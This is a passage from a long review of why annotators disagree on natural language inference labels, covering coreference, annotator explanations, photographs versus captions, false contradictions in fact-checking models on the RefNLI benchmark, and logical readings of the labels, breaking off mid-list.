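Neutral and contradiction were both among the labels in dispute for nearly half of the pairs with heavy disagreement. Jiang and de Marneffe did not break the causes down by the labels in dispute. Coreference probably causes a larger share of the disputes between neutral and contradiction than of disputes overall, because doubt about reference usually leaves annotators choosing between those two labels. Probabilistic enrichment often leaves them choosing between entailment and neutral instead. In Jiang and de Marneffe's example, someone says "It's absurd", Sir James nods, and annotators have to decide whether he agrees.

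Jiang and de Marneffe's example of coreference is less clear-cut than the sinking boats. The premise says that Nur Jahan, Jahangir's wife, had something built for her father, "who served as Mughal Prime Minister". The hypothesis is that her husband Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister. In ChaosNLI, 45 people chose neutral, 31 contradiction and 24 entailment. According to Jiang and de Marneffe, the pair is a contradiction if both sentences refer to the same prime minister, and neutral if father and husband could have held the post at different times. But both men are identified by name or family relationship, so annotators don't have to guess who they are. They still have to judge how likely it is that two members of one family held the same office, which is at least partly a question of plausibility. An annotator who knows that Jahangir was the emperor might choose contradiction without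 considering coreference or plausibility. The 24 votes for entailment look like misreadings.

Annotators can also mostly agree on a label when a pair has more than one possible reading. Of the 75 ChaosNLI pairs coded for coreference, 11 had at least 80 votes for a single label.

### One park and three labels

Some pairs divide annotators even when it is clear what the sentences refer to. In one pair, the premise is that a park established in 1935 "was given Corbett's name after India became independent", and the hypothesis is "The park used to be named after Corbett." The vote was 36 for entailment, 34 for neutral and 30 for contradiction, with an entropy of 1.581 bits, just short of the maximum of 1.585 for three labels.

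Jiang and de Marneffe trace the split to the time at which the hypothesis has to be true and to the words "used to", which suggest that the park has since lost the name. One can reconstruct the three labels as follows:

- *Entailment:* The park had the name at some time in the past, and the annotator asks for nothing more.
- *Neutral:* The annotator takes "used to" to mean that the name has changed since. The premise doesn't settle whether it has.
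- *Contradiction:* The annotator takes "used to" in the same way, but thinks that a writer who explains how the park got its name would have mentioned losing it.

The choice between neutral and contradiction then depends on the plausibility threshold, and telling everyone to assume the same park would not change it.

The label for one pair about papyrus depends only on an implicature. The premise is that some of the most authentic papyrus is sold at the Pharaonic Village in Cairo, and the hypothesis is that the village is the only place to buy authentic papyrus. "Some" usually suggests "not all", which would make the hypothesis false. But a speaker can withdraw that suggestion without being inconsistent, as in "Some students came. In fact, all came." Strictly, then, the pair is neutral. The original five annotators split three to two in favour of contradiction.

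Researchers inferred all these causes from the sentences and the votes. Jiang and de Marneffe pointed out that a split vote may arise because annotators estimate the same probability but round it to different labels, or because they settle on different interpretations and are each sure of their answer. They suggested asking annotators for written explanations to find out which.

### Asking for the reason along with the label

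In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected annotators' explanations for their labels in a dataset called LiveNLI. It has 122 MultiNLI pairs, made up of the 110 from the second round of coding and 12 on which all five original annotators had agreed. At least ten people from a pool of 48 native English speakers labelled each pair.

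The earlier e-SNLI collection asked people to explain labels that others had already chosen. In LiveNLI, annotators explained their own labels, and the instructions discouraged empty answers such as "the statement is ambiguous". These explanations may still be partly rationalizations, since people don't always know why they gave an answer.

Annotators had to assume that the premise was true and decide whether the hypothesis was "most likely to be true", "most likely to be false" or could be either. "Most likely to be false" is a loose threshold for contradiction. The question did not specify whether the two sentences described the same situation.

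Annotators could choose several labels if they were uncertain, but 83% of responses contained only one. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between people rather than from individuals who could not decide.

One researcher read the explanations for each pair and assigned the categories again. Likelihood and word meaning were still the most common. Coreference appeared in 17 of the 122 pairs, or 14%. The coders had earlier found it in 19% of 110 of the same pairs, working from the sentences and votes. So the original estimate was roughly right or slightly high.

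The explanations also showed that annotators sometimes judged different parts of the same hypothesis, a cause of disagreement that the original categories had covered only in part. In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of this stance. Some annotators asked whether he had a large following, while others accepted that he did and asked whether air strikes were the reason. In the second group, one annotator chose neutral, reasoning that his following might have another cause, and one chose contradiction, reasoning that nobody gains a large following overnight. Annotators disagreed about the main point of a sentence in 28 pairs.

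Jiang and colleagues included the 12 unanimous pairs to catch careless annotators. The most popular label matched the original label in all 12, but other labels also received votes, often for good reasons. In one pair, a museum displays some wax models, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. The share for neutral was 73%. One annotator chose both entailment and contradiction, arguing that a museum needs thousands of visitors to stay open, but that those visitors might all come for something more interesting. If 73% of people would call a pair neutral, five annotators will all do so about 21% of the time, so a unanimous vote of five does not rule out this much variation.

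### Two ideas about reference, one label

The most instructive case for the same-situation rule is a pair about the seasons. The premise is a transcribed remark by someone who is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." About 65% of the vote went to contradiction and 35% to neutral. Three of the explanations, with the assumptions they seem to rest on, were:

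| Label | Annotator's reason | Same season in both sentences? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The speaker is sick of winter, not summer | Yes | Either |
| Contradiction | Someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer | No | Loose |
| Neutral | The same person may also complain about summer heat | No | Strict |

The season and threshold columns are interpretation. Jiang and colleagues make the point about the seasons for the two contradictions, and the rest follows from the annotators' reasons. Two annotators chose the same label despite making opposite assumptions about reference, while two who made the same assumption chose different labels. Counting the contradiction votes would therefore give the wrong number of people who followed the same-situation rule.

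Jiang and colleagues found this kind of variation, in which people gave different reasons for the same label, in 16 pairs. However, the first explanation in the table is brief, and the annotator who wrote it may not have been thinking about reference. They might have treated a complaint about summer as false because the speaker never made it.

### Checking each label against its reason

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used annotators' reasons to help separate human label variation from annotation error. Four annotators relabelled 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs and wrote 1,933 explanations. In a second round, the same four judged whether each label and its explanation made sense together, making 7,732 judgments. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second round took place two months after the first and that the annotators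 judged the explanations blind.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data. One of their models counts a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected their own reason for it. The model's estimate of the chance of an error is about 7% for a typical annotator, and about 11% on average once differences between the four annotators are taken into account. By these estimates, the annotators stood by about nine in ten of their labels, even though a panel of five had originally split three to two on every pair.

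In the boat pair, this criterion can separate valid disagreement from error. One annotator writes "contradiction, because a boat cannot sink in two oceans", and another writes "neutral, because these may be different boats". Both will probably stand by their reasons two months later, so both labels remain valid. An annotator who chose entailment after misreading "Atlantic" as "Pacific" would probably notice the mistake.

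But an annotator can misread a sentence the same way twice, and the misreading will then count as valid. A sound label may also fail because its explanation is badly worded. The second round mixed everyone's explanations together, so an annotator who had never considered a second boat might find a colleague's reason convincing and reject their own. This change in the rule they used to answer would count as an error under the criterion.

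Whether a label counts as an error also seems to depend more on how strictly annotators judge their own labels than on how difficult the sentence pair is. In Chew and colleagues' model, an annotator one standard deviation more self-critical than average would reject about 21% of their own labels, while one equally far below average would reject about 2%, though this spread is a rough estimate because there were only four annotators. Differences between sentence pairs had little effect.

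### One truth or several

Chew and colleagues compared this definition of error with a more conventional one, in which a label is wrong if it differs from the consensus, meaning the label whose explanations received the most approvals. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on other pairs, but the odds that an annotator rejected their own reason were about a third lower. They concluded that annotators found their answers to ambiguous pairs coherent even when others disagreed.

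Much of this appealing result follows from how Chew and colleagues defined ambiguity. They counted a pair as ambiguous if annotators had accepted reasons for more than one label. On any other pair, nobody had accepted a reason for a second label, so annotators who departed from the consensus had also rejected their own labels. This makes departures look rare and self-rejections look common on unambiguous pairs, whatever the annotators were thinking. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the measure from the annotations and that it does not show what causes errors.

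Their evidence for momentary lapses is weaker still. The model needs repeated measurements to detect these, but the two "trials" for each label are two ways of scoring the same answer. The second oddly counts a label that differs from the consensus as correct if the annotator who gave it rejected the reason for it.

A third model tried to explain who accepted whose reasons. The variance in acceptance came from four sources:

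| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the judge was | 1.16 |
| The sentence pair | 0.94 |
| How well a particular judge and author agreed | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the explanation | 0.02 |

On a typical pair, a judge of average strictness would accept about 90% of explanations. A judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept 97%, and a judge one standard deviation stricter would accept 76%.

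Chew and colleagues took these figures as a sign that annotators hold different but consistent views of the correct answer. By their own formal test, the variance for authors and for judge-author combinations should then be much larger than the variance for sentence pairs, but it is much smaller. Some of the agreement between judges and authors may also come from people approving their own explanations. The clearest finding is that some judges were stricter than others. They may have followed different answering rules, but they might equally have had different standards for an adequate explanation. Chew and colleagues describe their diagnostic as evidence for human label variation, not proof of it.

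### What annotators leave unsaid

One might expect annotators who disagree about reference to mention it in their explanations, but they seldom do. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the explanations in LiveNLI and VariErr into eight kinds of reasoning, using a scheme called LiTEx that they had developed on e-SNLI. One of the eight is coreference, and it was among the less common in all three collections. In VariErr, the most common was "absence of mention", meaning that the premise does not contain the information in the hypothesis. (At one point the paper calls the VariErr explanations model-generated, but the annotators wrote them.)

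The coders put few explanations under coreference, but this is only weak evidence that the same-situation rule is unimportant. People tend not to explain what they take for granted. An annotator who assumes that both sentences describe the same boat will probably just write that the Pacific is not the Atlantic, which belongs under conflict or word meaning. The coders also gave each explanation only its most prominent category, so they would not have counted an assumption about reference that an annotator mentioned in passing.

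Annotators can give the same reason for different labels. Both projects included a pair in which an author begins with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches were unrealistic. Hong and colleagues compared the answers of eight annotators, four from each project. In LiveNLI, one annotator chose neutral because the text did not reveal whether the hunches were realistic. Another chose contradiction because "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." Both noticed the same gap in the premise, but the second treated the unsupported claim as false.

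That answering rule differs from both the same-situation rule and a loose plausibility threshold. Two other LiveNLI annotators who chose contradiction argued that the hunches were probably realistic, but this one did not. The rule resembles one possible defence of the label a student gave the SICK pair about sumo wrestlers and a water toy. It is hard to tell from one explanation whether the annotator was following a rule or made a mistake, but the reasoning recurs in other data.

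Three of the four LiveNLI annotators chose contradiction for the hunches, compared with one of the four in VariErr. LiveNLI's wording, "most likely to be false", may have encouraged this, but with four annotators in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

Annotators also had consistent habits. In VariErr, one annotator chose neutral nearly 60% of the time and another 44%, on the same pairs. Among four people who labelled the same 115 pairs in LiveNLI, one relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. Whether a pair is labelled neutral therefore depends partly on which annotators the researchers recruited.

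Hong and colleagues also found that annotators who gave the same kind of reason agreed on the label more often than annotators who agreed on the label gave the same kind of reason. The categories partly explain this, since "absence of mention" nearly always goes with neutral. But in LiveNLI, differences in reasoning were only loosely related to differences in labels. Two explanations showed the same kind of reasoning in 62% of comparisons when all four annotators agreed on the label, and in 60% when the labels were split two against two.

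### The same pairs with the photograph

Explanations leave much unsaid, so a more direct approach would be to show annotators the scene. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, did this with 225 SNLI pairs whose gold label was neutral. Annotators first judged each hypothesis against the caption and later, after other items, against the photograph it described. For each pair, the same five annotators from a pool of 21 judged both versions, each time giving a label, a short reason and a confidence score from 1 to 6. The researchers called the dataset VariNLI-VE (VE stands for visual entailment).

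If disagreement about captions came mainly from uncertainty about the scene, the photograph should have reduced it. The majority label did change for 51.1% of pairs. On average, turning the votes on the caption into the votes on the photograph meant moving nearly half of them to another label. But the annotators did not agree more often:

| | Caption | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.47 bits | 0.54 bits |
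| Pairs with a unanimous vote | 105 | 92 |
| Pairs with no majority | 4 | 8 |

The average difference in entropy was 0.07 bits, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so it could be zero. Three of the annotators also wrote the study, and without their votes the difference was 0.002 bits. Entropy fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85. Another 27 changed from one unanimous label to another.

The figure of 51.1% is not an estimate for SNLI as a whole, or even for its neutral pairs, because Riedler and colleagues chose the pairs using labels from an earlier project that had also replaced captions with photographs. They took equal numbers that this project had labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction, so two thirds of the pairs had already changed label once. The majority label changed for only about half of the pairs, which suggests that labels for photographs are open to dispute as well.

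As in LiveNLI, many disagreements seem to have been between annotators who were fairly sure of different answers. On pairs with a three-to-two vote, average confidence was 4.67 for captions and 4.76 for photographs, compared with about 5.4 for both on unanimous pairs.

The written reasons changed more often than the labels did. Riedler and colleagues compared each annotator's two explanations for the 170 pairs on which the disagreement had changed in amount or composition, a total of 850 comparisons. In 414, both the label and the reason changed, and in 234 both stayed the same. In 157, the annotator kept the label but gave a different reason. For example, one annotator thought that a caption ruled out a girl learning a new program because she was playing. When shown the photograph, the same annotator chose contradiction again, but because the girl's parents were not in the picture.

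In another 14 comparisons, the label changed although the reason was essentially the same. One annotator labeled a hypothesis set in Colorado neutral for the caption, because the people "could be in Colorado", but contradiction for the photograph, because there was no evidence that it was Colorado. This time the same person treated missing evidence as a reason for both labels.

### Why a photograph does not settle the question of reference

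A photograph shows which scene and moment the premise describes, but it also adds information missing from the caption. One caption mentions only a man, a gun and a dog, and the hypothesis is "A hunter is posing with his dog." From the caption alone, all five annotators labeled the hypothesis neutral. With the photograph, two stayed with neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting, not posing, and one chose entailment because he was clearly hunting. The labels changed because the photograph showed what the man was doing, so they could have changed even if no annotator changed their mind about which man the hypothesis described.

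New details can also raise questions that annotators can't answer. Once annotators can see two black dogs, their judgment of whether the dogs are pit bulls depends on how well they know dog breeds. A picture also shows only part of the scene. The annotator who noticed that the girl's parents were missing seems to have assumed that nothing outside the frame counted, but the parents could have been standing next to the photographer.

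Annotators had to judge whether the hypothesis was definitely true or definitely false given the premise. The instructions did not settle the matter either, because they did not specify whether the hypothesis had to be about the people in the caption or the photograph. An annotator could in principle apply the open-reference rule to both versions.

The choice of pairs is a bigger obstacle, because the study included none of SNLI's contradictions, such as the race car and the lonely road, where the rule about reference matters most. SNLI's annotators called the study's pairs neutral even with a single photograph in mind, and most would still be neutral under the open-reference rule.

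## RefNLI: pairs that may not be about the same thing

Fact-checking programs often rely on NLI models. Such a program retrieves sentences from a source like Wikipedia, treats each one as a premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and looks for entailments and contradictions. Nobody wrote the two sentences to describe the same situation, and many retrieved sentences are about something else. A model that has learned from SNLI to treat a caption for another scene as false may therefore report contradictions where there are none.

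Chen and colleagues tested for this in the same 2025 paper that pointed out the problem with the race car pair. They call the same-situation rule *reference determinacy* and their benchmark RefNLI. (A different Chen led the project that re-rated SNLI pairs on a probability slider.)

### Claims paired with retrieved sentences

Chen and colleagues took claims from two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC. For each claim, a keyword search returned ten passages from a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia. A RoBERTa model trained on several NLI datasets then compared the claim with every sentence in those passages. FEVER records which page holds the evidence for each claim, so the researchers could check the model's predictions on other pages, which were probably irrelevant. On those pages, the model predicted contradiction much more often than entailment, whether the claim was true or false.

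They then drew a random sample of pairs in which the sentence came from a wrong page but the model had still answered entailment or contradiction. They labelled 1,143 of these pairs themselves, using four labels:

- *Entailment* (37 pairs): the claim and the sentence probably refer to the same context, and the sentence fully supports the claim.
- *Contradiction* (66 pairs): they probably refer to the same context, and the claim is unlikely to be true given the sentence.
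- *Ambiguous* (135 pairs): it is unclear whether they refer to the same context, and the label depends on the answer.
- *Neutral* (905 pairs): the sentence cannot support or contradict the claim, whatever its words refer to.

One researcher labelled each pair and another checked it. Three of the researchers also independently labelled pairs for 102 claims and reached a kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for SNLI's three labels. Their instructions were to skip claims that were hard to understand, which probably raised agreement.

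The ambiguous label is for pairs on which the same-situation rule and the open-reference rule give different answers. In one such pair, the claim is that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001, and the sentence is that "he made his directorial debut" in 2009 with the film *Kambakkht Ishq*. The sentence contradicts the claim if "he" is Khan, but is irrelevant to it if "he" is someone else. RoBERTa predicted contradiction. The guidelines allowed annotators to search the web if needed, and looking up the film's director would show who "he" is, so the label also depends on how much outside information the annotator uses.

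Another claim is that Wales has a large region rich in coal deposits. The retrieved sentence describes prospective deposits of rare-earth elements in an unnamed place. Coal is not a rare-earth element, so the sentence is irrelevant even if the place is Wales. Chen and colleagues labeled the pair neutral, while RoBERTa again predicted contradiction.

Names sometimes made the decision easier. The researchers accepted that "Same Old Love" meant the same song in a claim and a sentence, but a surname alone was not enough to identify a person. They sometimes applied the ambiguous label quite loosely. One example in the guidelines pairs the claim about Welsh coal with a sentence about Newcastle, "the largest coal exporting harbour in the world". They called it ambiguous because Wales also has a small town called Newcastle, even though a small town is very unlikely to be the world's largest coal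 port.

### What the selection does to the scores

RefNLI includes only pairs that RoBERTa labeled entailment or contradiction, so RoBERTa was wrong on all 905 neutral pairs, and the pairs it correctly labeled neutral are missing. A model trained on similar data will probably repeat many of RoBERTa's mistakes, and its error rate on these pairs will then be higher than on retrieved sentences in general. RefNLI also lacks the contradictions that RoBERTa labeled neutral, so a model that misses the same kinds of contradictions will seem to find nearly all of them.

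Only 103 of the 1,143 pairs in the sample were entailments or contradictions. By this estimate, RoBERTa was clearly right at most 9% of the time when it gave either answer for a sentence from the wrong page, leaving aside the ambiguous pairs and any that the researchers skipped.

### Counting the false contradictions

Chen and colleagues then trained T5-large, a Google language model, on a combination of five datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI, VitaminC, an NLI version of FEVER, and ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool a model. They reported a *recall* of 92.4%, meaning that the model found 61 of the 66 real contradictions. Its *precision*, the share of its contradiction labels that were right, was 15.8%, so it must have labeled 387 pairs as contradictions, 326 of them wrongly.

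The same conversion works for the other labels and models. The answers always add up to 1,008, so the researchers evidently left out the 135 ambiguous pairs, although the paper describes an evaluation on all of RefNLI. The last row of the table is for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which they gave eight worked examples and no further training.

| Model and training data | Real contradictions found (of 66) | False contradictions | Neutral pairs labeled neutral (of 905) |
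|---|---|---|---|
| T5, all five datasets | 61 | 326 | 488 |
| T5, SNLI only | 62 | 676 | 199 |
| T5, MultiNLI only | 62 | 506 | 382 |
| T5, ANLI only | 60 | 255 | 606 |
| T5, VitaminC only | 55 | 225 | 610 |
| T5, FEVER only | 9 | 134 | 604 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 39 | 67 | 819 |

The figure of more than 80% false contradictions in Chen and colleagues' abstract is the share of contradiction answers that were wrong, not the share of neutral pairs that were labeled contradictions. For the T5 model trained on everything, 84% of contradiction answers were false, but the model gave that answer to only about 36% of the neutral pairs. The share of false answers was so high partly because neutral pairs outnumbered contradictions by almost 14 to 1. With equal numbers of each and the same error rates, about 72% of the model's contradiction answers would have been right.

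The model trained only on SNLI predicted by far the most false contradictions, as one would expect from a corpus that labels unrelated captions as contradictions. But it was also the only model trained entirely on photo captions, so its errors may instead reflect difficulty with encyclopedia text. In runs that left out one dataset at a time, false contradictions fell from 326 to 285 without SNLI, but fell further without ANLI (to 238) or MultiNLI (to 209). Chen and colleagues thought ANLI was the most useful dataset for detecting contradictions, based on a measure that does not depend on the model's cutoff between labels, but they warned that the datasets differed in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

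### Irrelevant sentences and unclear reference

The coal pair does not quite fit Chen and colleagues' explanation that the same-situation rule causes these errors. A model that assumed both sentences were about Wales should still have answered neutral, because a country can have both coal and rare-earth elements. The same is true of every neutral pair in RefNLI, because by definition no choice of referents makes any of them a contradiction. Assuming shared referents is therefore not enough to make a model get these pairs wrong. The model might treat every claim that the sentence does not support as false, or it might have learned a broader pattern from SNLI, where any caption for a different photo is labeled false.

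The scores exclude the 135 ambiguous pairs, which would have tested more directly how models handle unclear reference. Leaving them out was reasonable because none of the three labels is clearly correct for the pair about the director. But the resulting scores mainly measure whether a model recognizes an irrelevant sentence. That skill matters a great deal for fact checking, but it is different from noticing that "he" could be someone else.

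Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Trustworthy RAG*, where they built a tool for detecting misinformation in retrieved documents with the NLI classifier bart-large-mnli. They noticed that the classifier gave a contradiction score of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to text that was merely unrelated, so they designed their factuality score around entailment and looked for hostile content by other means. They mention this only as an observation and do not publish a count.

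Taking such answers at face value could lead to the wrong conclusion. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) used the same classifier to compare 400 sentences written by language models with passages from authoritative sources. The classifier labeled 131 of the sentences (32.8%) contradictions, and the study treats this rate as direct evidence of factual divergence. Some of the 131 may be real errors, but others may be about something the reference passage does not cover, and only a person reading both texts could tell which. The classifier also labeled 61.5% of the sentences neutral, so it evidently does not treat everything unsupported as a contradiction.

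### Gemini and later models

Gemini 1.0 Ultra made far fewer of these mistakes than any of the T5 models. It labeled 106 pairs as contradictions, and 67 of those labels (63%) were wrong. It correctly labeled about 90% of the neutral pairs but missed 27 of the 66 contradictions. Its overall accuracy was 88.1%, slightly below the 89.8% it would have scored by always answering neutral, which would have found no contradictions.

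That Gemini model dates from 2023, so its scores don't show how well current systems perform. The closest newer evidence comes from a different kind of test. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) gave seven small open-weight models artificial sentences such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. For the claim that John visited PlaceB, the correct answer is "cannot be determined". Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini Instruct and Gemma 3 12B scored above 85% on all the tests, while the other four models stayed below 60% when the sentence and the claim described different events.

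So some small models can tell that two events are different, at least when the sentences are short and name every person and place. The prompt's strict threshold, "must be false", also made the task easier than RefNLI. The largest current models may well do better on both tests, but these results cannot confirm that.

### Filtering the training data by shared words

If training data built on the same-situation rule causes false contradictions, removing the examples that depend on the rule should help. Chen and colleagues identified these examples by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in both sentences combined. They discarded training pairs labelled entailment or contradiction that scored 0.15 or less, then resampled the neutral pairs to balance the labels.

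The race car pair shares only the word "a" out of 17 different words, a ratio of 0.06, so the filter would drop it. The boat pair shares six of eight words, a ratio of 0.75, so the filter would keep it in the training data as a contradiction. The filter removes pairs about unrelated things but keeps nearly identical pairs that may describe different events. It can also remove contradictions that don't depend on any convention. In a made-up example, "Marie Curie died in 1934" contradicts "Curie was alive during the Second World War" because the name identifies the same person, but the ratio is only 0.08.

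Even so, false contradictions fell by about a third:

| T5 trained on all five datasets | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real contradictions found | 61 | 56 |
| False contradictions | 326 | 220 |
| Neutral pairs labeled neutral | 488 | 625 |

(The published results for entailment contain misprints. The starting precision repeats the figure for contradiction, and the recall after filtering is impossible with 37 pairs. The other figures imply that correct entailment answers fell from 33 to 30 and false ones from 95 to 63.)

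Chen and colleagues took this as further evidence that the same-situation rule in the training data causes errors later on. But among pairs with few shared words, the filter removed the entailments and contradictions and left the neutral pairs, so the model may simply have learned that sentences with little vocabulary in common are always neutral. This shortcut would work well on irrelevant Wikipedia sentences even if the model had learned nothing about reference.

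Filtering hardly improved the model's ability to tell contradictions from other pairs. It gave a real contradiction a higher contradiction score than a randomly chosen other pair 90.9% of the time before filtering and 91.2% afterwards. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a general shift towards predicting neutral. Users might get much the same effect by requiring a higher score before accepting a contradiction. A fairer test of the explanation would compare the filter with one that removed the same number of entailments and contradictions at random and balanced the labels in the same way.

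### Unclear reference in ChaosNLI

Chen and colleagues also asked whether unclear reference explains disagreement between people. ChaosNLI suits this question because its instructions let annotators decide whether the sentences shared a context. The researchers randomly sampled 500 of its SNLI pairs and 500 of its MultiNLI pairs and coded whether the reference was ambiguous, using the RefNLI procedure. It was ambiguous in about 47% of the SNLI pairs and 46% of the MultiNLI pairs.

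These shares are surprisingly high, given that Jiang and de Marneffe found coreference to be a source of disagreement in only 16% to 19% of the MultiNLI pairs they coded. Some gap is expected, since a reference can be unclear without dividing the annotators. But RefNLI counts a pair as ambiguous only if the label depends on the reference, which should have narrowed the gap. The true share is uncertain because Chen and colleagues published no measure of agreement for this coding and may have applied "ambiguous" too broadly. For example, they treated Newcastle as ambiguous because it could mean the town in Wales.

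The majority label was more often neutral for pairs with ambiguous reference and more often entailment or contradiction for pairs with clear reference. This would happen if many annotators used the open-reference rule when nothing tied the sentences together. It could also happen if hypotheses that introduce new people or events are both harder to link to the premise and more likely to add information that the premise doesn't settle. An annotator could then label such a pair neutral because of the added information, without thinking about reference.

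### A correlation that does not measure disagreement

Chen and colleagues went further and claimed that unclear reference makes people disagree more about neutral and contradiction. For each group of pairs, they calculated the correlation between the number of neutral votes and the number of contradiction votes. They took a correlation of −1 to mean that annotators agreed perfectly on which of the two labels applied, and higher values to mean more confusion. The published correlations are:

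| ChaosNLI pairs | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reference | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Unclear reference | −0.61 | −0.25 |
| All | −0.08 | −0.37 |

By that standard, annotators agreed more when the reference was unclear, because those correlations are closer to −1. Chen and colleagues write the opposite in the text. Swapping the table's rows for clear and unclear reference would make it match that claim, as well as their claim about entailment and neutral. The table and text are the same in the February 2025 preprint and the version published that April.

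The bottom row also looks odd. The figure for all SNLI pairs lies outside the range of its two groups but inside the range for MultiNLI, and the figure for all MultiNLI pairs lies inside the range for SNLI. The correlations between entailment and contradiction show the same pattern. This can happen by chance when two groups have very different average votes, but more likely someone swapped the two corpora's totals.

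Correcting the rows would not fix the argument, because the correlation does not measure disagreement. Suppose the votes for neutral and contradiction are 55 and 45 on one pair, 50 and 50 on a second, and 45 and 55 on a third. Annotators are about as divided as they can be between two labels, yet the correlation is exactly −1, because each additional vote for neutral is one fewer for contradiction. Now suppose three other pairs are unanimous, one for each label. The correlation is then −0.5, even though nobody disagrees.

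The correlation also depends on how common each label is. If 70% of a set of unanimous pairs were neutral and the rest were split equally between the other two labels, the correlation would be −0.64, even with no disagreement. Since pairs with unclear reference lean towards neutral, their correlation could be closer to −1 for this reason alone. This may explain the pattern in the printed figures. If so, the rows are in the right order and the text is mistaken.

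The same flaw undermines the broader claim that people confuse neutral with contradiction more than any other two labels. Annotators disagreed more often over entailment and neutral, both in Jiang and de Marneffe's count for MultiNLI and in the agreement figures for SNLI.

A better test would calculate, for each pair, how often two randomly chosen annotators would split between neutral and contradiction. With *n* neutral votes and *k* contradiction votes out of 100, that chance is

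2*nk* / (100 × 99).

It is zero for a unanimous pair, about 51% for an even split between the two labels, and 44% for the pair about experienced boat pilots. A clearly higher average for pairs with unclear reference than for the others would support the claim that unclear reference also divides annotators between neutral and contradiction. Until someone reports that comparison, the claim is plausible but untested, and the coding supports only a link between unclear reference and neutral majority labels.

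## Which logical reading the SNLI labels follow

Two readers who agree that both sentences describe the same boat must still agree on what it means for one sentence to entail or contradict the other. SNLI gave its workers only the phrases "definitely true" and "definitely false", which can be translated into logic in more than one way. In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) set out three logical readings and tried to determine which one a model learns from the labels.

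### Three definitions of the labels

In the table, *P* → *H* means "if *P*, then *H*" and is false only when *P* is true and *H* is false. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". □ means "in every possible situation" and ◇ means "in at least one possible situation".

| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | *P* → *H* | *P* → ¬*H* | ¬(*P* → *H*) ∧ ¬(*P* → ¬*H*) |
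| Strict conditional | □(*P* → *H*) | □(*P* → ¬*H*) | ◇(*P* ∧ *H*) ∧ ◇(*P* ∧ ¬*H*) |
| Existential import | ◇*P* ∧ □(*P* → *H*) | ◇*P* ∧ □(*P* → ¬*H*) | □¬*P* ∨ (◇(*P* ∧ *H*) ∧ ◇(*P* ∧ ¬*H*)) |

The material conditional depends only on what is actually the case, and it leaves no room for neutral pairs. A pair is neutral only if *P* → *H* and *P* → ¬*H* are both false, but the first is false only when *H* is false, and the second only when *H* is true. Blanck and colleagues found the labels defined this way in two earlier papers, whose writers had overlooked the problem. About a third of SNLI's pairs are neutral, so its labels cannot follow the material conditional.

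The strict conditional covers every possible situation. It matches the instructions for SNLI's checkers, who were asked to consider every photo that the first caption could fit.

Existential import adds to the strict conditional the condition that the premise can be true. Blanck and colleagues thought this suited SNLI because each premise describes a photo that somebody took. The two readings give different labels only when the premise is impossible, as in the invented example "A man is taller than himself". Under the strict conditional, this premise both entails and contradicts every hypothesis, because a counterexample would need a situation in which the premise is true. Under existential import, it is neutral towards every hypothesis.

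Both readings still require a decision about which situations count as possible. Blanck and colleagues suggest only that the situations should be similar enough to the real world. Under either reading, someone who ignores far-fetched situations will find more contradictions.

### From two labels to a third

Each reading also determines how the labels of different pairs fit together. The example in SNLI's instructions has the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and three hypotheses:

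- *Entailment:* "There are animals outdoors."
- *Neutral:* "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- *Contradiction:* "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Now take the sentence about animals as a new premise and the one about puppies as its hypothesis. Under both the strict conditional and existential import, the label must be neutral:

1. The puppies sentence is neutral towards the original premise, so some possible photos of two dogs running through a field show puppies chasing a stick, and others do not.
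2. The original premise entails that there are animals outdoors, so all of these photos show animals outdoors.
3. Some photos of animals outdoors therefore fit the puppies sentence and some do not, which is the definition of neutral.

If the couch sentence is the hypothesis instead, it follows only that the animals sentence does not entail it. A photo of the running dogs shows animals outdoors but no pets on a couch. The two sentences need not contradict each other, because the couch could be in a garden. Blanck and colleagues criticize an earlier paper for claiming that a contradiction always follows in such cases.

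The material conditional gives an odder result, because the new pair's label would depend on whether the dogs actually ran through the field. If they did, the couch sentence is false and the animals sentence contradicts it. If they did not, the new pair's label cannot be inferred from the two original labels.

If a premise and its contradictory hypothesis are swapped, the strict conditional requires the new pair to be a contradiction too. Existential import requires a contradiction if the original hypothesis can be true and neutral if it cannot, so the swap separates the two readings only when it cannot. Without checking whether it can, one may conclude under existential import only that the swapped pair is not an entailment. In this example, both readings require a contradiction because pets can sit on a couch.

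### Testing a trained model

SNLI has no labels for most of these new pairs, so Blanck and colleagues tested the answers of a model trained on it. They built the pairs in three ways:

- They swapped the premise and hypothesis of an SNLI pair.
- They combined two SNLI hypotheses that shared a premise.
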